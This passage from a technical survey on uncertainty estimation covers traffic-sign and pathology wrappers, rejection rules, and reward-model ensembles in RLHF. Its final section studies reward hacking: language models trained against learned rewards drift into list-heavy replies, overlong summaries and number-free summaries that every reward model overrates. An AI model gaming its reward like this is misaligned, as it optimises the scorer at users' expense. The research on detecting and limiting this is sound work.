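For 200 cases without an error, the bound is about 3.4%. A bound of 0.72% requires roughly 960 such cases. If the leaf contains errors, the bound follows from the binomial distribution by the same reasoning. Five errors in 1,000 cases give an observed rate of 0.5% and a bound of about 1.6%.

Adding branches to the tree separates situations more finely but puts fewer calibration cases in each leaf. A leaf with 200 cases cannot have a bound below 3.4%, however good the network is. The 99.9% also applies to each leaf separately. A tree with eight levels of branches can have up to 256 leaves, and with 256, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as about one in four.

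Experts can read a single tree and check whether its branches make sense, but the bound can jump at a branch. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, built a wrapper for a network that detects pedestrians, using about two million cases from a driving simulator. In one of their examples, the estimated chance of error was 16% for a pedestrian 11.450 metres away and 43% for one at 11.451 metres.

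Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives to the single tree, including random forests, which average many trees, and "fuzzy" trees, which average several leaves of one tree. Random forests had a slightly better Brier score than the single tree (0.119 against 0.122), but the fuzzy and other soft versions were worse, at 0.136 to 0.163. All five showed far more overconfidence, meaning that more of the Brier score came from stating too low a chance of error. Part of this is probably an artefact of the usual calculation, which groups cases with identical estimates and compares each estimate with the group's error rate. Smoother methods give nearly every case its own estimate, so many groups contain a single case with an error rate of 0% or 100%, and even a good estimate then looks badly calibrated.

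Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues compared the wrapper with conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (2023). They found that the wrapper gave more reliable probabilities for single answers, which is unsurprising because conformal prediction was not designed to provide them. For prediction sets, a combination of the two methods adapted best to different inputs.

### Reading one sign over ten images

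A car takes many pictures of a sign as it approaches, and combining them can correct mistakes made on individual images. Groß, Kläs and colleagues extended the wrapper to such series in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023). They used a German benchmark of 1,307 series, each with 29 or 30 photographs of one physical sign, and randomly assigned 522 series to training, 392 to calibration and 392 to testing.

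The benchmark has no weather data, so Groß and colleagues added nine simulated defects to the photographs: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. The training images had each defect at low, medium and high intensity. For calibration and testing, they made 28 versions of each series, using situations drawn from 2.7 million realistic ones generated from German weather records and street locations. Only motion blur and artificial backlight could change within a series. They took ten consecutive images from each version, starting at a random point, which gave 10,976 test series.

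The system combined the network's predictions by majority vote. After each image, it chose the class predicted most often so far and broke ties with the latest prediction. Voting therefore changed nothing for the first two images, but it still cut the average error rate over all ten positions from 7.89% to 5.57%. By the tenth image the error rate was 3.69%, partly because the sign looks larger as the car gets closer, which also made single-image predictions more accurate.

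To estimate the uncertainty of the voted answer, Groß and colleagues gave the decision tree four more factors:

- the share of predictions so far that agree with the voted answer
- the number of images so far
- the number of different classes predicted
- the total certainty of the predictions that agree with the voted answer, where certainty is 1 minus the original wrapper's error bound

They limited the tree to eight levels, required at least 200 calibration cases per leaf and set the confidence at 99.9%. The table compares the new tree with simpler ways to estimate the uncertainty of the voted answer. Lower is better in both columns.

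| Answer | Uncertainty | Brier score | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest image | Bound for the latest image | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote | Bound for the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Vote | Product of all bounds so far | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote | Highest bound so far | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote | Lowest bound so far | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote | New tree | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

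Voting alone lowered the Brier score from 0.0661 to 0.0498, mostly because fewer answers were wrong. The new tree lowered it further to 0.0356, so slightly less than half of the total improvement came from better uncertainty estimates. Agreement between images was the most useful new factor. Adding only the share of agreeing predictions gave a score of 0.0370, and also adding total certainty gave the same score as using all four factors.

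The new wrapper gave an error bound of 0.72% for 65.9% of cases. The original wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and covered just over half as many cases. A driving system that allows a 1% chance of error could therefore use about two-thirds of the voted answers, even though the network misreads almost 8% of individual images.

### Why multiplying uncertainties fails

If each of two images has a 10% chance of error, multiplying gives a 1% chance that both answers are wrong. This is correct only if the errors are independent. A dirty lens that makes the network read 50 as 80 in one image will probably do the same in the next. If the errors always occur together, the chance that both answers are wrong is still 10%. For ten such images, the chance that all the answers are wrong is also 10%, but multiplying would give one in ten billion.

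The product is also the wrong formula for a majority vote, even with independent errors. It gives the chance that the model is wrong on every image, but a vote across three images can fail when the model is wrong on only two. If the model has an independent 10% chance of error on each image, the chance of at least two errors is 2.8%, while the product is 0.1%.

In the traffic-sign study, multiplying produced over 100 times as much overconfidence as using only the bound for the latest image. Its Brier score was still slightly better, so an engineer who looked only at that score would have missed the overconfidence. The score was better because most answers were right, and the Brier score improves when the stated uncertainty on right answers is low.

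Using the lowest bound in the series avoids the independence assumption, but it tends to select bounds that are too low by chance. Using the highest bound is safer but overly cautious, since one blurred image keeps the uncertainty high even after nine clear ones. The new tree doesn't need a formula for how errors combine, because the calibration data show how often voted answers are wrong when, for example, eight out of ten predictions agree.

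### Conditions the bounds depend on

A leaf's bound covers the average error rate in that leaf, so it can badly understate the risk when a factor that nobody listed is present. For example, branches in front of a sign are not among the nine simulated defects. Suppose that branches partly hide 1% of the signs in a leaf for clear, dry weather, and that the network misreads half of these and 0.1% of the rest. The leaf's overall error rate is then about 0.6%, which is consistent with a bound of 0.72%, even though the chance of error for a sign behind branches is 50%.

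Newer work avoids a fixed list of factors. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) describes an add-on for models that locate objects in images from a verbal description. The add-on finds similar cases in a held-out set and estimates uncertainty from how often the base model was right on them. However, it relies on another pretrained model to measure similarity, and the held-out set must still contain cases like the new one.

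Another weakness of the traffic-sign study is that its defects were simulated. Groß and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real images because the simulations are realistic and other studies report similar gains from combining answers. These are good reasons to expect voting to help on real roads, but the 0.72% bound depends on the network's exact error rates under real rain and dirt. In the pedestrian study, the simulator also supplied exact weather values, which a car would have to measure with imperfect sensors.

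Calculating the bounds assumes that the calibration cases are independent, but the images in the traffic-sign study were not. If the calibration set resembled the test set, about 72,000 calibration images had the 0.72% bound, with an observed error rate of roughly 0.6%. If the model always classified the ten images in a series either all correctly or all incorrectly, there would be only 7,200 independent cases, and the bound would be about 1%. Using 28 versions of each series would loosen it further. The bounds did hold on the test set, which contained different series, with no measurable overconfidence.

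Like the conformal guarantee, the bounds require calibration data that match the conditions of use. The tree offers some protection against a mismatch. If the only change is that it rains more often, more of the car's inputs fall in the rain leaves, and the bounds for those leaves still apply. But a new camera could change the error rate within every leaf.

Wrong labels also weaken the bounds. In an example from Kläs and colleagues, a test must show with 99.99% confidence that a network misses fewer than 0.2% of stop signs. On 100,000 images of stop signs, the network can miss at most 148 and still pass. If up to 0.1% of the labels might be wrong, and each wrong label might hide a miss, the limit falls to 63.

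### Checking the scope

The traffic-sign study left out the scope check because all its images came from within the intended scope. Its results therefore don't show how well the complete wrapper would work in a car that might leave that scope.

Some scope checks are simple, such as using GPS to detect when a car is abroad. Kläs and colleagues suppose that half of all out-of-scope use happens abroad and that GPS detects 99% of those cases, so the check catches 49.5% of out-of-scope use. They consider it questionable to include more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs in a safety calculation. Engineers can measure how often such a detector raises false alarms, but not what share of out-of-scope inputs it catches, because they have no representative sample of those inputs. Kläs and colleagues still recommend these detectors as a last line of defence.

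Fraunhofer IESE has since worked on a more general check. *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) measures the statistical distance between recent inputs and the training data. *Part 2* (2024) converts this distance into an uncertainty estimate, using a curve fitted to batches of increasingly corrupted images. For a traffic-sign network, the estimate was between 0 and 0.11 on ten batches of traffic signs and between 0.88 and 1.00 on ten batches of house numbers.

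House numbers are an easy test, since a traffic-sign network can't classify any of them correctly. For a network that detects people, the estimate was around 0.44 on street scenes from another dataset, but Fraunhofer IESE gives no actual error rate for comparison. The curve also comes from simulated corruptions, so the objection about representative samples still applies. Because the method compares batches of images (50 per batch in the traffic-sign calibration), it could respond too slowly to a single strange image.

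### Tests on real data and use in industry

The wrapper has also worked on real measurements outside driving. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) used blood samples from 100 healthy donors in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*. A laboratory instrument measured each cell with lasers, and small neural networks identified four types of immune cell. The wrapper estimated the uncertainty for each cell, and the sum of these estimates gave a range for each cell type's share of a sample.

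The ranges usually contained the true share, and they tended to be wider where the network's estimate was clearly off. In one sample, high uncertainty drew attention to cells that people had labelled inaccurately and the network had classified correctly. In another, the network was wrong and the range was too narrow. Jöckel and colleagues suggest this may be because cells from the same sample are not independent. The calibration set had 2.3 million cells, but they came from only 33 donors. This study also left out the scope check.

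There is little evidence from industrial use. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a project with IAV, an automotive engineering company, in which the partners applied the wrapper to an existing AI component and the institute trained IAV's staff in workshops. The project shows that a company can add the wrapper to a model it already has, but the description gives no error rates or other performance figures. The driving studies also don't measure how the wrapper performs in vehicles on the road. They come from the institute that developed the wrapper, and Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence* advertises the institute's offer to add uncertainty estimates to companies' existing models. The institute is also involved in Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty*, a project that contributes to ISO/IEC TS 25223, an international technical specification on uncertainty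 in AI systems.

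## From a score to a safe action

An uncertainty score improves safety only when a rule turns it into a decision. The hospital's rule sends a case to a doctor when the network's confidence falls below 80%. Whether 80% is the right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with the burden of a doctor's review.

### Chow's rule

Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and abstaining $c$. If the top class has probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected cost of $1-p$. Answering is worthwhile when this is no more than the cost of abstaining:

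$$1-p\le c,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p\ge 1-c.$$

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces this rule to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. Under the rule, the hospital's 80% threshold is correct if a wrong diagnosis is five times as bad as a review. If it is fifty times as bad, the threshold should be 98%.

A single threshold is not enough when some errors are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general form, which compares $c$ with the expected cost of the proposed answer $\hat y$:

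$$r(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell(y,\hat y),$$

where $\ell(y,\hat y)$ is the cost of answering $\hat y$ when the truth is $y$. Suppose a missed melanoma costs 1, a needless biopsy 0.1 and a doctor's review 0.02. The network may then answer "benign" only if the probability of malignancy is at most 2%, but it may answer "malignant" even if there is a 20% chance that the lesion is benign.

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. Suppose answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right only 70% of the time. With $c=0.2$, the rule accepts them at an expected loss of 0.30 each, compared with 0.20 for a review. If the network is underconfident, doctors spend time reviewing cases that it would have got right.

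*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice. But the rule can tolerate some error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability is on. At $c=0.2$, the decision is the same for 0.88 and 0.96.

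Recalibrating the scores or moving the threshold can correct miscalibration, but neither helps if right and wrong answers have similar scores. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking of cases. Better ranking required scores with additional information, such as the model's internal features or the predictions of several models. They cite earlier studies with conflicting findings on whether calibration helps or harms abstention. This may be partly because temperature scaling can reorder cases only when there are more than two classes.

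Unfamiliar inputs cause a different problem. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the model can't determine the right answer, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. An ordinary classifier's probabilities support only ambiguity rejection, because they divide 100% among the known classes and leave no share for "none of these". *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) gives examples with an unknown class where Chow's rule accepts every input it should reject, and others where it rejects every input it should accept.

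A system may therefore need a familiarity check as well as a confidence threshold. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a separate check can run before the model and save the computation of a prediction, but it doesn't take into account where the model makes mistakes. Training the model and the rejection rule together can improve both, since the model no longer has to fit cases that the system will reject. This requires a new training method, so it can't be used on a finished model.

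### Error against answer rate

Lowering the threshold makes the system answer more cases and usually make more mistakes. To see the whole trade-off, an evaluator sorts labelled cases from most to least confident and calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The evaluator then plots these error rates as a curve against the share of cases answered.

The best possible curve depends on the base model's accuracy $a$. A perfect ranking puts every right answer before every wrong one, so the error rate at answer rate $r$ is

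$$e(r)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } r\le a,\\[2pt] 1-a/r & \text{if } r>a.\end{cases}$$

For a model with 95% accuracy, the ideal error rate is zero until the system answers 95% of cases, then rises to 5% when it answers all of them. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the error rate stays at 5% however many cases the system answers. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap between the real and ideal curves to noisy labels, a model too simple for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and practical problems such as distribution shift. Of these, an add-on fitted to a frozen model mainly affects the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot also warn against comparing systems by the area under the curve alone, because this favours models that were more accurate to begin with.

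Each threshold is one point on the curve. Suppose a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, and an alarm catches 80% of the errors but also flags 10% of the correct answers:

| | Sent to people | Answered by the model | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Right answers | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The model now answers 86.5% of cases, and the error rate among its answers falls from 5% to about 1.2%. People review the other 1,350 cases, and the model was already right in 70% of them. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the alarm is worth using when a review costs less than about 30% ($400/1{,}350$) of what an error costs.

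Both the reviewers' workload and the remaining error rate depend on how often the model is wrong. If a distribution shift raises the number of errors to 2,000 and the alarm still works equally well, people receive 2,400 cases, and the error rate among the remaining 7,600 answers is 5.3%. The hospital would need almost twice as many reviewers as before the shift, and the error rate would still be slightly higher than it was before the shift without an alarm.

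Staffing can also determine the threshold. If doctors have time for only 1,000 reviews, the hospital should send them the 1,000 cases with the highest expected cost, even if Chow's rule would send more. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method that minimises cost while keeping the rejection rate below a fixed limit.

### What happens after a rejection

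Blocking a wrong output turns it into a missing output. In *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) argue that a missing output is easier to handle, because the rest of the system can notice it and react. Which reaction is safe, however, depends on what the output was for.

Simply discarding an output is safe when another will arrive in time. A car travelling at 50 km/h with a camera that takes 30 frames a second moves less than half a metre between frames. If the system rejects one picture of a traffic sign, it can use the next. But a dirty lens could make it reject every picture, so it also needs a limit on how long it can go without an answer. Khokhar and colleagues say that occasional rejections are acceptable in sign recognition if a correct reading still comes early enough for the car to brake or steer.

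In a pedestrian detector, a rejection would probably trigger emergency braking. Braking is safer than ignoring a possible pedestrian, but false alarms would be a problem. At 30 frames per second, rejecting one frame in 1,000 would cause an emergency stop about every 33 seconds. Waiting for several rejections in a row would avoid most of these stops but delay the response to a real pedestrian.

A rejected steering command is harder to handle than a rejected frame, because the car still needs a steering angle. Repeating the last command might be fine on a straight road, but it could take the car out of its lane in a bend. The system therefore needs a fallback controller, a simpler program that engineers have verified for a limited set of conditions. For example, it might keep the car in its lane while braking to a stop.

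Switching to the fallback is safe only if the car is still in a state the fallback can handle. An alarm that sounds after the car has entered a bend too fast may come too late. The fallback also needs working inputs. If a fogged camera caused the uncertainty, a fallback that uses the same camera to find the lane will probably fail too. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

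Deferring to a person suits decisions that can wait. A pathologist can look at a slide the next day, but a driver who has not been watching the road can't safely take over within a second.

### SPROUT

Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, introduced SPROUT, a wrapper that blocks a classifier's doubtful outputs. SPROUT uses the classifier's predictions and probabilities but not its weights. It combines nine uncertainty measures of four kinds:

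- Two measures check whether the input is unusual, using the normal range of each feature and an autoencoder's reconstruction error.
- Two use the classifier's own output, namely its top probability and the entropy of its probabilities.
- Four use other models, including separate "checker" classifiers and copies of one model trained on different parts of the data.
- One checks whether the classifier gives the same answer for the most similar training examples.

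A random forest passes or blocks the output based on these scores. It never receives the original input, so the same forest can work with new datasets and classifiers. Most of the measures still need training data from each new task.

Zoppi and colleagues gathered 33 public datasets, covering network attacks, fake biometric readings, hardware failures, connected devices and simple images. They ran eight classifiers on each dataset, trained the forest on the results from 29 datasets and tested it on the other four.

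The best result was for logistic regression on SDN20, a network-attack dataset. The classifier was wrong in 22.63% of cases. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of outputs, including every error, so it lost almost no correct answers. This is less useful than it sounds, because one of the checkers is XGBoost, a much more powerful classifier, and a team that can train it as a checker could use it instead of logistic regression.

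SPROUT did much worse with a decision tree on UNSW-NB15, another network-attack dataset. In every 10,000 cases, the tree made 1,480 errors. SPROUT blocked about half of them, along with roughly 500 correct answers. That left about 740 errors among 8,760 answers, so the error rate fell from 14.8% to 8.4%. Zoppi and colleagues report 7.4% because they count the remaining errors as a share of all cases, including the blocked ones.

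The 2026 journal version covers 35 datasets and more than 20 classifiers, including image networks and classifiers trained without labels. For images, Khokhar and colleagues trained the decision stage on three datasets and tested it on a fourth. When AlexNet, an older image network, classified food photographs, SPROUT caught about 80% of the errors, cutting the share of cases with an unblocked error from 16.7% to 3.3%. It caught nearly all errors on CIFAR-10, but only a small share on photographs of flowers and facial expressions. For classifiers trained without labels, it at least halved the errors, though many remained on one industrial dataset.

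In the version for labelled tables of data, agreement with the checkers and resampled copies accounted for about 87% of the random forest's total feature importance, compared with 6% for the classifier's own top probability and entropy. SPROUT therefore resembles an ensemble of different kinds of model, and it needs a similar amount of computation. Classification took about four times as long for labelled tables and five times as long for images. Khokhar and colleagues suggest using only the faster measures when time is short, but these were among the least informative for labelled tables.

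In these tests, the classifier's training and test cases came from the same dataset. The results therefore show how well SPROUT catches ordinary mistakes, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work with new cameras, new kinds of attack or other distribution shifts.

### TRUECAM

*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRUECAM, a wrapper for models that analyse microscope slides of lung cancer. The models distinguish adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, a distinction that affects the choice of treatment. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the work in June 2026, but the figures here come from the 2025 preprint.

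Software divides each scanned slide into hundreds or thousands of small tiles. TRUECAM has four parts, and the retraining they need depends on the base model. Zhang and colleagues used Inception-v3, an image network that they trained for this task, and several large pathology models, including UNI and CONCH, that other teams had pretrained on many kinds of slide.

| Part | Purpose | Inception-v3 | UNI and CONCH |
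| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNGP | Makes uncertainty depend on distance from the training data | Train the whole network with SNGP | Train a new classifier on frozen features |
| Tile elimination | Removes tiles that do not help to identify the subtype | Retrain on the remaining tiles | Train a separate model to select tiles |
| Conformal prediction | Returns one subtype, or both if uncertain | No retraining | No retraining |
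| Scope check | Rejects slides of other tissue | No further training | No further training |

Of TRUECAM's parts, only conformal prediction could be added to any finished classifier without changing it. The scope check needs no training of its own, but its reported performance depends on the retrained parts. TRUECAM is therefore a redesigned model with a conformal add-on when used with Inception-v3. It is closer to a wrapper for UNI and CONCH, because the pretrained part, which takes a lot of computation to train, stays frozen.

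The main data were slides from 941 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US collection. In each of many random splits, Zhang and colleagues used 100 patients for calibration and 89 for testing. The original Inception-v3 misclassified about 14 of the 89. With a 95% coverage target, TRUECAM abstained on about 15 patients and misclassified fewer than four, an error rate of roughly 5% among the patients it classified.

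Abstention explains only about half of this improvement. SNGP and tile elimination together raised accuracy from 84% to about 90% before TRUECAM abstained on any patient, which would reduce the errors from 14 to about nine. A hospital that added only the conformal step to its existing network should expect more errors than TRUECAM, more abstentions or both.

A stricter target greatly reduced the share of patients who received an answer. With SNGP and 99% coverage, the error rate among patients who received an answer was 1.9%, but the reported differences between methods imply that the system gave a single correct answer for only about 32 of the 89 patients. On slides from a second US collection, it did so for about 66 of 316, even though Zhang and colleagues had recalibrated the system with 100 patients from that collection.

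The retrained parts helped less when the base model was already good. UNI was about 93% accurate without them, and they reduced its error rate by a tenth, to roughly 6%. TITAN, another pretrained model, was already right more than 95% of the time, so it met the 95% target without the conformal step. Adding that step produced empty sets for some patients, which left them without an answer.

To test TRUECAM on unfamiliar tissue, Zhang and colleagues used slides from 631 patients with cancers of the bladder, adrenal gland, uterus or eye. The original models often labelled these as one of the two lung cancers. Without a scope check, coverage fell from 95% to about 48% when half of the patients had one of these other cancers. This drop is expected because neither available answer was right for those patients.

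The scope check for Inception-v3 reached an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.876 for the original network's probabilities. But catching 99% of the unfamiliar slides meant rejecting 39% of the lung cancer slides. The best score also varied by model. Average tile probabilities worked better than SNGP's uncertainty for Inception-v3 but worse for CONCH, where their AUROC was 0.750, compared with 0.984 for SNGP's uncertainty.

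The check will miss some unfamiliar slides, so TRUECAM returns both subtypes more often to compensate. It adjusts the threshold using calibration data that include slides known to be unfamiliar. This kept coverage close to 95% over a wide range of mixtures, but a kind of tissue missing from the calibration data could still cause more errors than planned. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their detection threshold may not hold for such slides.

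### When people receive the deferred cases

Zhang and colleagues expect deferral to let pathologists concentrate on the hardest cases and reduce their mental load, but they did not test this. No pathologist diagnosed the deferred patients as part of the study, and the effect on patient outcomes is unknown. Pathologists might also overrule answers that TRUECAM gave with confidence. The researchers call for trials of these decisions before clinical use.

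Human error could cancel much of the benefit. In the earlier example, people received 1,350 cases and the model made 100 errors on the rest. If people misjudged 10% of their cases, the total would be 235 errors, less than half the original 500. If they misjudged 30%, it would be 505, slightly more than with no alarm. People are likely to misjudge a larger share of deferred cases than usual, because the alarm selects difficult ones.

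Some of these cases need more than a second look. If a tissue sample is poorly preserved, the pathologist may need a new sample or a different test. An alarm that also shows why a case was deferred, such as unfamiliar tissue or two equally likely subtypes, could help the pathologist choose the next step.

Zhang and colleagues propose using the pathologists' diagnoses of deferred slides to improve the model and its calibration. Deferred slides are useful for training but make a poor calibration set on their own, because they are harder than average. They also include none of the errors that the model made with confidence. To find those errors, the hospital would have to review a random sample of answered cases too. With 100 errors among 8,650 answers, a sample of 300 would contain three or four.

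## Uncertainty penalties when training on learned rewards

A hospital can send a doubtful case to a doctor, but a language model in training produces far more answers than people could check. Engineers can instead use uncertainty to lower a doubtful answer's score, so that training does not reinforce it.

### Training against a reward model

Developers of chatbots commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

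1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. A reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The usual loss treats the probability that people prefer answer $y_2$ to $y_1$ as $\operatorname{sigmoid}(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))$, where $r$ is the score and $x$ the prompt.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

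Step 3 usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

$$\text{average reward}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the answer probabilities of the trained model $\pi$ have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. It generates $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest reward.

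Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, and the reward model's errors are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring answer is then overrated by about 2.5 on average. Training adds a second problem because it makes the language model's answers less like the ones that people compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

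Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the learned reward but lowers true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this using a large "gold" reward model instead of paying people to judge every answer. The gold model labelled the comparisons, a smaller reward model learned from them, and researchers optimised against the smaller model while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined, according to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026).

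### Three ways to combine several scores

The add-on replaces the single reward model with an ensemble of $k$ reward models, and lowers the reward when they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{min}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\bigl(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\bigr)^2.$$

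The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the size of the variance penalty. With three reward models and $\lambda=0.1$, three answers might score as follows:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 6, 5, −2 | 3 | −2 | 1.73 |
| C | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The mean rule picks B over A, while the minimum and variance-penalty rules pick A. B's scores have a variance of about 12.7, so its penalty is 1.27. With a multiplier below about 0.08, the variance-penalty rule would pick B too. If C is a bad answer that all three models overrate, every rule still picks it over A and B.

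The minimum and the variance penalty also require the reward models' scores to be comparable. The training loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the preferences it predicts. If the third model's scores are 10 higher, A scores 2, 2, 12 and B scores 6, 5, 8. Both rules then switch from A to B, but the mean's ranking stays the same. *Helping or Herding* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

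### Gains over a single reward model

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of reward-model ensembles as a defence against over-optimisation in language models. They fine-tuned five copies of one pretrained model on the same comparisons, varying only the random initial weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges.

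With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation in these tests, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to stop it, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

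Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and varied both the pretraining and the fine-tuning. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five models with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with a document.

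The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on both the Reddit and conversation tasks.

Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to choose summaries of Reddit posts and measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting model. With a single large reward model, it won 85.3% of the time on average. With an ensemble of five reward models, it won 87.3% of the time when they shared pretraining and 90% when each was pretrained separately. Separate pretraining therefore more than doubled the gain over the single model, but it required pretraining five models, which few teams can afford.

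The judge in this comparison was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's mistakes. A second judge, the language model PaLM 2, was not trained on that data. Its ratings also favoured separate pretraining for Reddit summaries, but showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble for best-of-n conversation replies. In reinforcement learning, its ratings showed more over-optimisation than the first judge's.

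The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of members. The mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and the minimum did worse overall. Coste and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for cautious rules, perhaps because their noisy labels made the individual reward models' errors larger and less alike.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found several real examples of answer C. After training for helpfulness, about half of the replies contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Training for factual consistency made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, which avoids errors by saying less. The ensembles with separate pretraining prevented none of these changes, because all their members rewarded them.

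Some of these habits began as weak patterns in the data. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries of Reddit posts, and training then made the summaries far longer than any they had compared. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction when outputs are this far from their data, so their scores agree where they should show uncertainty.

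In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) had already found that disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble only weakly predicted their errors. They trained one reward model on a full set of summary comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then used that model to label a subset of the data and trained ensembles on those labels. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36.

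In a separate test with human labels, Gleave and Irving let the ensemble choose 4,096 comparisons to learn from. Choosing the ones its members disagreed on most worked no better than choosing at random. The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated even though the disagreement was uninformative. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. The later gains from separate pretraining support this explanation, although the remaining shared errors must have other causes too.

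Adding reward models to an ensemble cannot remove an error they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) considers reward models drawn independently from the same training procedure. It proves that optimising the mean of $n$ such models approaches the result of optimising the procedure's average reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. That result is the best achievable if the average reward is correct, but if the average overrates long answers, a larger ensemble will overrate them more consistently.

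A weak KL penalty makes the remaining error more harmful. The optimal language model multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the probabilities to add to 1. Overrating an answer by 2 therefore multiplies its relative probability by 7.4 when $\beta=1$ and by 55 when $\beta=0.5$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles, but their theorem explains why the list and length habits persisted.

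### What disagreement can measure

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the error that averaging removes from the error that it leaves. Suppose $J$ reward models have comparable scores, each with an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$. Then

$$\text{error variance of the mean}=\sigma^2\Bigl(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Bigr),\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

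With four models and $\sigma^2=1$:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

As the errors of an ensemble's reward models become more alike, averaging removes less of the error and the models disagree less. A variance penalty is therefore weakest when averaging leaves the most error.

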